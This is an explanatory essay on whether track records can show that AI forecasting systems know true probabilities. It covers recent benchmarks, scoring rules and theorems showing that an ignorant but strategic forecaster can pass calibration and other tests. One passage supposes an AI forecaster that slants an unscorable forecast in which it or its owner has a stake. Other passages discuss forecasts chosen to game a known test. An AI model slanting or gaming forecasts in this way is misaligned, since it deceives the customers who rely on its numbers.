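# Can a Track Record Show That a Superhuman AI Forecaster Knows What It Claims?

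## AI forecasting systems and the problem of trusting them

An AI forecasting system is a computer program that answers questions about the future with probabilities. A user types in a question, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until Christmas, and some minutes later the program returns a number, say 23%, usually with a page of reasons. It is built around a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. In 2026 the best of these systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on several public measures, and customers are already paying for their forecasts. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and the startup Mantic has also worked for the British government.

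Anyone can check a forecast about next month by waiting a month. But people also ask AI forecasting systems about 2040 and 2100, and for those forecasts a customer has little to go on except the system's track record, which is a list of its past probability forecasts and their outcomes. Statisticians and economists studied how much a track record can prove about a forecaster long before language models existed, and some of their answers are discouraging.

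### Forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast gives the chance, as a number between 0 and 1, that an event will happen by a stated date. The question must define in advance what counts as a yes, and the forecaster must answer before the outcome is known. The question "resolves" once the date arrives and the outcome is known.

A single resolved question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win the site's summer tournament at 15%, as Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot won, but that doesn't by itself show that the users were wrong, because events with a true chance of 15% happen about one time in seven. Judging the users requires many of their forecasts and a rule for combining the results.

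The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages the results over all questions. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 70% to one that does not, and 20% to another that does not, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average is 0.18. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

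Squaring the error gives a forecaster who cares only about the score a reason to report its true belief. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and reports 70%, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% to look bold gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Any report other than 70% gives a worse expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

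Calibration is a different measure. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. A forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 mornings, and it rains on 45 of those days, then says 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 5. The second forecaster is also calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the first's 0.25. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, accordingly describe the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

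### What the systems consist of

A language model on its own gives mediocre probability estimates. Better systems run the model inside a program that makes it do research first. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one such system, built at an arm of the hedge fund Bridgewater. The program starts several copies of a language model on the same question. Each copy repeatedly searches a news database, using the results to choose its next search, and then writes down its reasoning and a probability.

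Several copies are necessary because single runs are erratic. A run may miss a key article, use the wrong historical base rate, or occasionally produce an outlier for no visible reason. Taking a simple average of the runs helps a great deal. When Alur and colleagues instead had a language model read all the runs and pick a final number, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to the outliers. Giving a supervising model a narrower job did work. It looks for points on which the runs disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and only then gives a number.

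The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, so a model may say 60% when the true probability is about 85%. The system therefore pushes every forecast away from 50% along a fixed curve. For instance, doubling the logarithm of the odds turns 60% into about 69% and 10% into about 1%. The customer sees a number that engineers have adjusted to improve the track record, not one that any model in the system stated. This is respectable engineering, but it matters when someone asks what the system "believes".

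Other builders vary the method. The startup Cassi AI has its program break a question into sub-questions before it searches. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic feeds its system paywalled datasets. Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past predictions to decide which to read. Builders can also give a system a snapshot of old data, ask it about an event that has since happened, adjust the program, and run it again, which they couldn't do with a human forecaster. But the answer can leak into these tests through the model's training text or a search result with the wrong date, so only forecasts made before the outcome was known belong in a track record.

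Alexander tested a system from the company FutureSearch by asking how likely it was that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8, with four lines of argument and 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but three forecasters who have read the same literature can share the same mistake, and the outcome may not be known until 2040.

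### Where the systems stand in late 2026

The human benchmark for AI forecasters comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began collecting checkable predictions from political experts in the 1980s and found that most did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of consistently good forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

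Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated contest that compares AI systems with each other and with superforecasters. Epoch AI points out that the answers cannot have been in any model's training data, because the questions concern events that have not happened yet. There are two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and are often about one-off events that require more judgment, with less data to look up.

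Figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* show that GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points when it was the best model on ForecastBench. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close around November 2026. In July 2026, four months before the projected date, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest, followed by submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above that median in the preliminary rankings.

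Cassi's system and the superforecasters were "statistically indistinguishable" in the sense that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the hypothesis that they are equally accurate and could not reject it (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The result does not establish equality, because a noisy comparison would also fail to separate two forecasters of somewhat different skill. The institute itself calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead.

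A larger weakness is that the institute last polled superforecasters in 2024, and the current systems have answered none of the same questions. To compare the two groups, it adjusts the scores for the difficulty of each set of questions, and it concedes that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no result had appeared by early December. In October the columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI system, on an index where perfect forecasts earn 100 and always forecasting 50% earns 50. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. Harford remarks that all of them are closer to guesswork than to omniscience. The index's two reference points fit a formula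 (one minus the square root of the Brier score, times 100) by which 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and 62.8 to about 0.138.

Critics have focused on the market questions because the systems receive the current market price along with each one. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public scores as of 11 August, Dominus (2026) concluded that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price it was given. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the related complaint that a system anchored to the market will change its forecast whenever the market moves. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the complaint does not depend on who makes it, because a system that repeats a good price will have a good record.

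The other landmark is the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to both people and programs. In the edition decided on 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, on questions such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot, which beat the systems of four funded startups. He says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Unlike ForecastBench at present, the cup is a direct contest on shared questions, but it is small. Alexander counts about fifty questions in a cup and warns of "a heavy dose of luck", and the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. *Telling the Future* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen and who a year earlier had thought the machines well behind, calls such placings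 "exhibition results". In a separate Metaculus comparison with hired professionals, reported by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, the humans finished ahead by a margin too small to be meaningful.

None of this makes the systems superhuman, which from here on means more accurate than the best human forecasters on questions that resolve. This definition excludes questions that never get an answer. Experts disagree about whether the systems will become superhuman. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events because, they argue, most of the remaining error is chance that no forecaster can remove. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, leans about 70 to 30 towards the view that the systems will keep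 improving.

### What people want the record to certify

A track record is rarely the only evidence about a human expert. An engineer who says that a bridge will hold can give the calculations to another engineer to check. AI systems also write out their reasoning, and a reader can check whether a cited source exists and whether the arithmetic is right. But Xu and colleagues caution that a system's reasoning can be coherent without being faithful, that its conclusion may not follow from the preceding steps, and that this fault is hard to spot in forecasting because nobody yet knows the answer. The volume of research also makes checking harder. Telling the Future estimates that a language model does in half an hour the research that would take its author a week.

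Checking the reasoning is an even weaker safeguard if the system is superhuman, because a reviewer who finds its forecast absurd may be the one who is wrong. Alexander had a mild version of this problem with systems that are only about as good as people. He asked about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause on which his own movement is spending heavily, and got 1% from FutureSearch and 2.2% from Preseen. He decided that such systems are not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he could not determine that from their success with elections and oil prices.

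People are asking nonetheless. In a project that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes, AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 5% by 2050. Someone who wants to lean on a number like that, and points to the system's track record in support, could mean any of three claims:

1. The system's past forecasts were accurate.
2. The system knows the true probabilities of the events it forecasts.
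3. The system will report honestly on the next question.

Past accuracy is the easiest of these to certify, provided the list of predictions is complete. Harford recalls that Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising his more successful predictions.

It is hard to infer from a good track record that a forecaster knows the data-generating process, meaning the true probabilities that govern the outcomes. A program that copies market prices has a record as good as the market's but understands nothing about oil or elections. Economists and statisticians have also proved that, for a broad class of tests, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass no matter what happens.

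A track record also doesn't show that a forecaster will answer the next question honestly, because it can know the truth and not report it. A system might answer a thousand questions about interest rates and football as well as it can, and then be asked about something in which it, or the company that owns it, has a stake. Its earlier answers would look the same whether or not it was about to slant this one. A proper scoring rule gives the system a reason to be honest only if the forecast will be scored, and a forecast about 2100 won't be scored until most people now relying on it have died.

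## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every evening and claims to know the data-generating process behind the weather. A tester who knows nothing about weather wants to use the track record to check this claim. If the claim is true, the forecaster is informed, meaning that it knows the true probabilities and reports them. An ignorant forecaster knows nothing about the process but may know exactly how the tester will judge the record. A test is any rule that takes the forecasts and the outcomes and returns pass or fail. Ordinary statistical tests work well when forecasters report honestly, but may not when a forecaster picks its numbers in order to pass. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the study of this problem "strategic hypothesis testing".

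### Passing by arithmetic

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a simple test. After a set number of days, the tester compares the average forecast probability of rain with the fraction of days on which it rained, and fails the forecaster if the two differ by more than some tolerance. An informed forecaster will probably pass if the record is long enough, because chance errors average out.

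An ignorant forecaster can pass as well, with nothing but arithmetic. It keeps a running error, which is the sum of its forecasts so far minus the number of rainy days so far. When the running error is negative it forecasts 1 (certain rain), when it is zero it forecasts 0.5, and when it is positive it forecasts 0. Here is the strategy over ten days of arbitrary weather, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day:

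| Day | Running error before | Forecast | Outcome | Running error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 7 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 8 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

Whatever the weather, the running error never gets further from zero than 0.5. The first forecast of 0.5 leaves an error of either −0.5 or +0.5. When the error is −0.5, the forecaster predicts 1, so rain leaves the error unchanged and a dry day moves it to +0.5. When it is +0.5, the forecaster predicts 0, so a dry day leaves the error unchanged and rain moves it to −0.5. After m days the average error is therefore at most 0.5/m. In the table, the average forecast is 0.55 and the frequency of rain is 0.5, a gap of 0.05.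 After 100 days the gap would be 0.005.

An informed forecaster does worse on this test. If rain each day is a fair coin flip and the forecaster correctly says 50% every day, the gap after 100 days will average about 0.04, eight times the ignorant forecaster's.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, analyse a strategy almost identical to Olszewski and Sandroni's, but it opens with 0 instead of 0.5. They show that no method can guarantee an average error below 0.5/m, so the version in the table is as good as any. They also point out that their strategy amounts to forecasting, each day, whatever happened the day before. The forecasts in the table follow the same pattern from the second day on. A forecaster who does this corrects its past mistakes by what Perdomo and Recht call "proper accounting" and needs no view about the future.

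The table shows that this forecaster did badly. Its Brier score is 0.525, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every day. It rained on only two of the five days when it forecast a 100% chance of rain, and on two of the four when it forecast 0%. A more careful tester would have caught these errors by checking calibration.

### Calibration and dice

A calibration test groups the days by forecast. A common score is the average gap between each group's forecast and the frequency of rain on those days, weighted by the number of days in the group.

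A fixed rule turns the record so far into one definite forecast, and no such rule can pass this test on every sequence of outcomes. Foster and Hart (2021) give a short demonstration in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Suppose it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

In 1998 the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes by randomising its forecasts. It might, for example, use a die to choose between saying 70%, with probability 1/3, and 50%, with probability 2/3. Even an adversary who controls the weather and knows these odds can't tailor the weather to the forecast if it has to choose the weather before it sees the roll. Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals refused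 the paper without sending it to referees because their editors thought the result "cannot be true". The paper had first come out as a technical report in 1991.

Foster and Hart later found a procedure simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster uses only round numbers, say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each of these it keeps a tally called the gap: the number of rainy days among the days that received this forecast, minus the number there should have been. If it has said 60% on ten days and rain fell on eight of them, the gap at 60% is +2. If it has said 70% on ten days and rain fell on six, the gap at 70% is −1. Each evening it does the following:

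1. If any of the round numbers has a gap of zero, announce that number.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has a positive gap and the higher one a negative gap. There must be such a pair, because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive.
3. Choose between the two at random, giving the number with the smaller gap proportionally better odds.

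With the gaps just described, the forecaster says 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. If it rains, the gap at 60% gets worse (from +2 to +2.4) if the forecaster said 60%, and the gap at 70% gets better (from −1 to −0.7) if it said 70%. A dry day has the opposite effects. The odds in step 3 make the expected worsening and the expected improvement nearly cancel whether or not it rains. The remainder is proportional to the distance between neighbouring round numbers, so spacing them more closely gives a smaller error. With steps of 10 percentage points, a slightly refined version of the procedure brings the average calibration error down to 5 points in the long run.

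The forecaster doesn't need the dice if the tester is a little more lenient. A strict calibration test treats days with a forecast of 69.9% and days with a forecast of 70% as unrelated groups. Foster and Hart prove that if the tester blends neighbouring groups smoothly, a forecaster following a fixed rule can pass on every sequence, even when the outcomes depend on forecasts already made public.

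They suggest calling the procedure "backcasting" rather than "forecasting", because it only repairs the past record. They also think it may partly explain why real forecasters, including superforecasters, are so often well calibrated. They don't claim that superforecasters consciously balance their errors, and they acknowledge that superforecasters must also do well on Brier scores, which is harder. They argue that calibration is so easy to achieve that finding it shouldn't impress anyone.

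Hart proves that a forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ forecasts. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points takes 1,000 forecasts, and 5 points takes 8,000. Over the fifty or so questions of a Metaculus Cup, the same formula guarantees only that the expected error is at most about 33 points. This gives testers limited reassurance, because luck also disturbs an informed forecaster's calibration over fifty questions, so a tester who wants informed forecasters to pass has to allow a large error.

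A tester could add further checks. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, consider weather that keeps repeating the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, even when the tester looks at odd and even days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so a tester who looks only at days that follow two dry days will find that it rained every time, though the forecast was 50%. This suggests testing calibration on many subsets of days at once. In 2003, however, Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that for any list of such checks that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some strategy passes them all in the long run, whatever sequence of wet and dry days occurs. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out.

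### Sandroni's theorem

In the same year Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, left calibration behind and considered tests of any form whatever. His theorem requires only one property of the test, which is that it passes the truth. A test passes the truth with probability 1−ε if an informed forecaster has at least that chance of passing, whatever the data-generating process happens to be. The number ε is the risk of failing someone who is right, and testers usually want it small, say 5%. The theorem for a record of fixed length, as Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, set it out, is this:

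*If a test passes the truth with probability 1−ε, then there is a forecasting strategy that uses no knowledge of the data-generating process and passes the test with probability at least 1−ε on every possible sequence of outcomes.*

In symbols, write T(f, s) = 1 when the test passes forecasts f on the sequence of outcomes s, and write f^P for the forecasts of someone who knows the process P. The theorem assumes that

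P[ T(f^P, s) = 1 ] ≥ 1−ε for every process P,

and concludes that there is a way of randomising forecasts, with probabilities Q, such that

Q[ T(f, s) = 1 ] ≥ 1−ε for every sequence s.

An informed forecaster has a 5% chance of failing because the weather may turn out oddly. An ignorant forecaster has the same chance of failing whatever the weather does, because it uses random draws to choose its forecasts and those draws may turn out badly. A test is called manipulable if an ignorant forecaster can pass it with high probability on every sequence of outcomes. If a test has a fixed length and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass it, then the test is manipulable.

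### The proof

The argument uses the minimax theorem, a result about games that John von Neumann proved in 1928. The children's game of matching pennies shows how it works. Two players each put down a coin, and the first player, Ann, wins if both coins show the same side. If Ann knew that her opponent would show heads 70% of the time, she could show heads and win 70% of the time. Whatever her opponent's odds are, Ann can win at least half the time if she knows them. The minimax theorem implies that she can also win half the time without knowing them, which she can do in this game by tossing her coin.

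In general, suppose that for each randomised strategy the opponent might reveal, a player has a reply that wins with probability at least v. Then the player has a single randomised strategy that wins with probability at least v against all of them. As Hart notes, this does not follow by logic alone. Every child has a mother, for example, but no woman is the mother of every child. The inference holds in games because the players can randomise and, in von Neumann's version, each has only finitely many options.

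We can prove Sandroni's theorem using a game between the forecaster and an opponent conventionally called Nature. Nature chooses a sequence of n outcomes, and the forecaster chooses what to forecast after every possible history. The forecaster wins if it passes the test.

1. Suppose that Nature has to go first and reveal the odds with which it will choose each sequence, though not the choice itself.
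2. A list of odds for every possible sequence is a data-generating process. For two days the list might be 40% for wet then wet, 10% for wet then dry, 20% for dry then wet, and 30% for dry then dry.
3. From the list the forecaster works out the chance of rain on each day, given the days before. In the example, the chance is 50% on the first day, then 80% after a wet day or 40% after a dry one.
4. If the forecaster announces these chances, it is an informed forecaster. Since the test passes the truth, it wins with probability at least 1−ε.
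5. This works for any odds that Nature might reveal. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has one randomised strategy that wins with probability at least 1−ε even if Nature reveals nothing.
6. Nature could choose any particular sequence for certain. The forecaster's strategy must therefore pass with probability at least 1−ε on each sequence separately, which is what the theorem claims.

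A forecast can be any number between 0 and 1, so the forecaster has infinitely many options, and Sandroni had to use Ky Fan's later version of the minimax theorem. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) states a slightly weaker result, in which the ignorant forecaster's chance of passing is above 1−ε−δ for any positive δ, however small. The difference has no practical importance.

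Foster and Vohra say the deeper reason lies in step 2. Randomising usually helps a player by keeping the opponent guessing. But whatever mixture of data-generating processes Nature chooses is itself a data-generating process, and the test already has to pass a forecaster who knows it.

Suppose a test has one question, whether it will rain, and the forecaster says 50%. If it rains, the tester can't fail the forecaster, because 50% might have been the true probability, and a test that failed that forecast would fail an informed forecaster half the time when the true probability was 50%. The tester can only fail someone who gave a very low probability to what then happened, so an ignorant forecaster can safely say 50%. Over many days the tester has more evidence, but can still fail forecasters only on sequences that their own forecasts made unlikely. Sandroni's theorem shows that a forecaster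 who randomizes their forecasts in the right way can always keep the risk of failing down to ε.

The theorem also covers tests that seem much harder to fool than a comparison of averages. In one test that Olszewski and Sandroni consider, the tester makes an altered copy of the forecasts by moving each one a small fixed amount, up if it was 50% or lower and down if it was higher. The tester then calculates how probable the actual outcomes were under the original forecasts and under the copy. If the original forecasts are the true probabilities, the outcomes will in the long run be far more probable under them than under the copy, and the tester fails any forecaster for whom this doesn't happen. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can randomize its forecasts so that, whatever the outcomes, it passes this test with probability as close to 1 as it likes.

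### Records of unlimited length

Sandroni's theorem covers records of a fixed length, which leaves open whether a tester with no time limit could eventually expose an ignorant forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2008 that removing the limit does not help. Their tester can collect outcomes forever, can fail the forecaster at any date, and never has to declare a final pass. The test must be sequential, meaning that the decision to fail someone on a given date depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to then. If a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes such a test with probability 1−ε, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with probability 1−ε−δ, again for any positive δ.

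The proof sets up the same game against Nature, but the minimax theorem doesn't automatically apply when there are infinitely many days. Olszewski and Sandroni solve this by limiting the forecaster to a finite set of forecasts each day. These forecasts must be close enough together that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can round to the nearest one and still be almost as likely to pass.

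Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, went further and let the tester wait for the entire infinite record before giving a verdict. No real tester can do this, but if even such a tester fails, the problem can't be a shortage of data. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can still pass if the test is a Borel function, a very mild condition that any test someone could describe in practice would meet. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that some tests violate this condition and can't be manipulated, but nobody could carry them out.

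Offering a fee for forecasts and charging a penalty for failing the test generally doesn't screen out ignorant forecasters either. Suppose a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, and the penalty is $100,000. This forecaster faces an expected penalty of at most $5,000 and will accept a fee of that size. But an ignorant forecaster can keep its risk of failing only slightly above 5% on any sequence of outcomes, so it will accept a fee slightly above $5,000. Olszewski and Sandroni show that the same problem arises with any penalty and any length of record, even if the ignorant forecaster judges the offer by the worst possible sequence. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) describes an exception in which the expert can acquire further information, which the tester can use to write a contract that experts accept and ignorant forecasters refuse.

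### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem provides a strategy for each test, but the strategy may differ from test to test because the test determines who wins the game in the proof. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass every sequential test that passes the truth with a probability of at least one half. For any strategy, there is some test in this family, and some sequence of outcomes, on which it is almost certain to fail.

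Keeping the test secret helps only if the forecaster can't guess what the tester is likely to do. If the tester picks one of ten tests at random and the forecaster knows the odds, the ten tests and their odds amount to a single test, as Foster and Vohra point out. If all ten tests pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, so does the combined test, and the theorem still applies.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the ignorant forecaster's numbers are close to the true probabilities, and the forecaster knows no more about tomorrow's weather after passing the test than it did at the start. The forecaster in the table said 0 or 1 on nine days out of ten, and it would have done the same if the true chance of rain had been 50% every day.

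Such a forecaster's predictions can still be useful. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller in a strange city deciding whether to unpack an umbrella. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can follow a simple rule, such as taking the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 70%, without studying the forecaster's history. The rule works as well for forecasts made by balancing past errors as for forecasts based on meteorology. Perdomo and Recht prove a more general version, in which a forecaster who balances the right set of past errors produces forecasts that a user can treat, for a chosen set of purposes, as though the outcomes had been drawn from them. A customer who wants only this doesn't need to know whether the forecaster understands the weather. But the guarantee covers only averages over a long series of forecasts whose outcomes arrive along the way, not any single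 forecast, such as one about 2100.

The theorem limits how much passing a test adds to other evidence that a forecaster is informed. It doesn't show that forecasters with good records are ignorant, or even that many of them are. A meteorologist with a good record very likely knows some meteorology, and there is usually other evidence of that, such as a degree and a working model of the atmosphere. If a test passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster using the right strategy also passes with probability at least 95%. An informed forecaster passes with probability at most 100%, so a pass can multiply the odds that the forecaster is informed by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the forecaster was informed should raise that to at most about 51%.

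The minimax argument proves that a strategy exists but, as Sandroni and Shmaya stress, doesn't show how to find it. Mathematicians have found explicit procedures for calibration, and Foster and Hart's takes a few lines, but there may be no practical way to work out what to forecast for an arbitrary test.

### The argument against trusting AI predictors

The theorem has survived two decades of scrutiny. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), published in June, still cites it as the basic result on testing experts, and adds that testers can tell informed experts from ignorant ones if they relax what they require of the test slightly or assume more about the world. Whether the theorem gives anyone a reason to distrust AI forecasting systems therefore depends on whether its assumptions hold for them. Written out in full, the argument for distrust has five premises:

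1. The test must pass the truth for every data-generating process.
2. The forecaster knows the test and aims to pass it.
3. The forecaster can compute the strategy that passes.
4. The tester judges the forecaster alone.
5. The test sees only the forecasts that the forecaster announced.

If all five hold for an AI forecasting system, it would very probably have passed the test even if it knew nothing about the events. Its pass is then almost no evidence that it knows the true probabilities, and gives a customer no reason to rely on it for claims that nobody can check.

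Premise 1 reflects the tester's ignorance. A tester who can't rule out any data-generating process in advance has to be fair to a forecaster who knows the true process, whatever it is, even if every event is a coin flip. Many familiar rules break this premise. For example, a rule that fails everyone with a Brier score above 0.2 will fail an informed forecaster when every event is a coin flip, because nobody can expect to do better than 0.25. A tester who uses this rule assumes that the events are more predictable than coin flips, which may well be true.

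Premise 2 concerns both what the forecaster knows and what it is trying to do. Olszewski and Sandroni's forecaster sees the test, or correctly anticipates it, before making its first forecast. It is a strategic forecaster because it chooses its forecasts to pass that test. A system that simply reports its best estimates is not strategic, even if those estimates are poor. But the engineers who adjust its output could also act strategically, since they know how the public contests are scored.

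The minimax proof shows that a strategy for passing the test exists, but not that a forecaster can find it. Premise 3 fills that gap. Fortnow and Vohra show that for some quick and simple tests, finding such a strategy would be as hard as solving problems that computer scientists believe can't be solved in a practical amount of time.

Premise 4 rules out using one forecaster to expose another. The forecaster has no competitors in the game against Nature, but it has many on a public leaderboard and may not know what they will predict.

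Premise 5 limits the tester to the forecasts the system made as events unfolded, and excludes what it would have forecast if events had gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) presents a test that also uses these other forecasts, and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing.

The argument needs all five premises. If one is false of real systems, the theorem no longer shows that their records are worthless as evidence of knowledge, but the tester still has to find a test that exploits that premise's failure.

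## What an accuracy score shows, and how many questions it takes

The public rankings don't satisfy Premise 1, which requires a test to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever process generates the data. ForecastBench and Metaculus rank forecasters by accuracy, and even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't predict coin flips accurately. Sandroni's theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule such as "trust any system with a Brier score below 0.1", and an ignorant forecaster has no strategy that is sure to satisfy that rule. How much a good score proves depends on what goes into it and how much of it is luck.

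### The two parts of a Brier score

An ignorant forecaster can achieve good calibration with nothing but bookkeeping. For this reason Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts by the Brier score, which is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. To compute the two parts, put all the questions that received the same forecast into one group. Suppose a group contains a share w of all the questions, its forecast was p, and a fraction f of its events happened. Then, adding over the groups:

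- calibration score = sum of w × (p − f)²
- refinement score = sum of w × f × (1 − f)
- Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score squares the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, so a gap of 10 percentage points counts as 0.01. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. A group adds nothing if all or none of its events happened, and adds the most if half did.

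Take 1,000 questions, on 300 of which the event happens, and three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 90% on 300 questions (270 happen) and 4.3% on 700 (30 happen) | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Sorts the questions the same way, but says 70% and 20% | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.085 |

The second forecaster is no better calibrated than the first but can tell most of the events from the non-events, which removes nearly three quarters of the error. The third can tell them apart equally well but assigns the wrong probabilities. Foster and Hart identify expertise with the ability to sort events from non-events, which the refinement score measures. The probabilities assigned to the sorted groups don't affect this score. A forecaster who said 0% before every rainy day and 100% before every dry one would have a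 perfect refinement score and the worst possible Brier score. The forecasts would still be very useful to anyone who noticed they were reversed.

The forecaster in the previous section's ten-day table had a Brier score of 0.525, of which 0.305 is calibration error and 0.22 is refinement. It rained on half of those days, so a forecaster with no ability to sort rainy days from dry ones would have had a refinement score of 0.25. Foster and Hart's dice would have removed most of the 0.305 over a longer run, but they don't help a forecaster sort the days.

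The refinement score is unreliable by itself when forecasts rarely repeat. If someone says 50.01% on the first day, 50.02% on the second and so on, each day forms its own group, and a group of one can't contain mixed outcomes. The refinement score is then zero, and the calibration score accounts for all of the forecaster's error. AI forecasting systems often give answers such as 6.83%, so a tester has to group nearby forecasts before splitting their Brier score into calibration and refinement. The total Brier score doesn't depend on the grouping.

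### Why nobody can guarantee a low score

Suppose the events are fair coin flips. A forecaster who says p has an expected Brier score of

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²,

which is never below 0.25. It follows that no strategy, with or without dice, can guarantee a score below 0.25 on every sequence of outcomes. If one could, it would also score below 0.25 on coin flips. An ignorant forecaster can therefore guarantee good calibration but not a good Brier score, and a system that scores 0.1 over many varied questions has information of some kind about the outcomes.

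Even an informed forecaster can't guarantee a low score, because the score also depends on the questions. If an event has true probability q, an informed forecaster expects a score of q(1 − q) on it.

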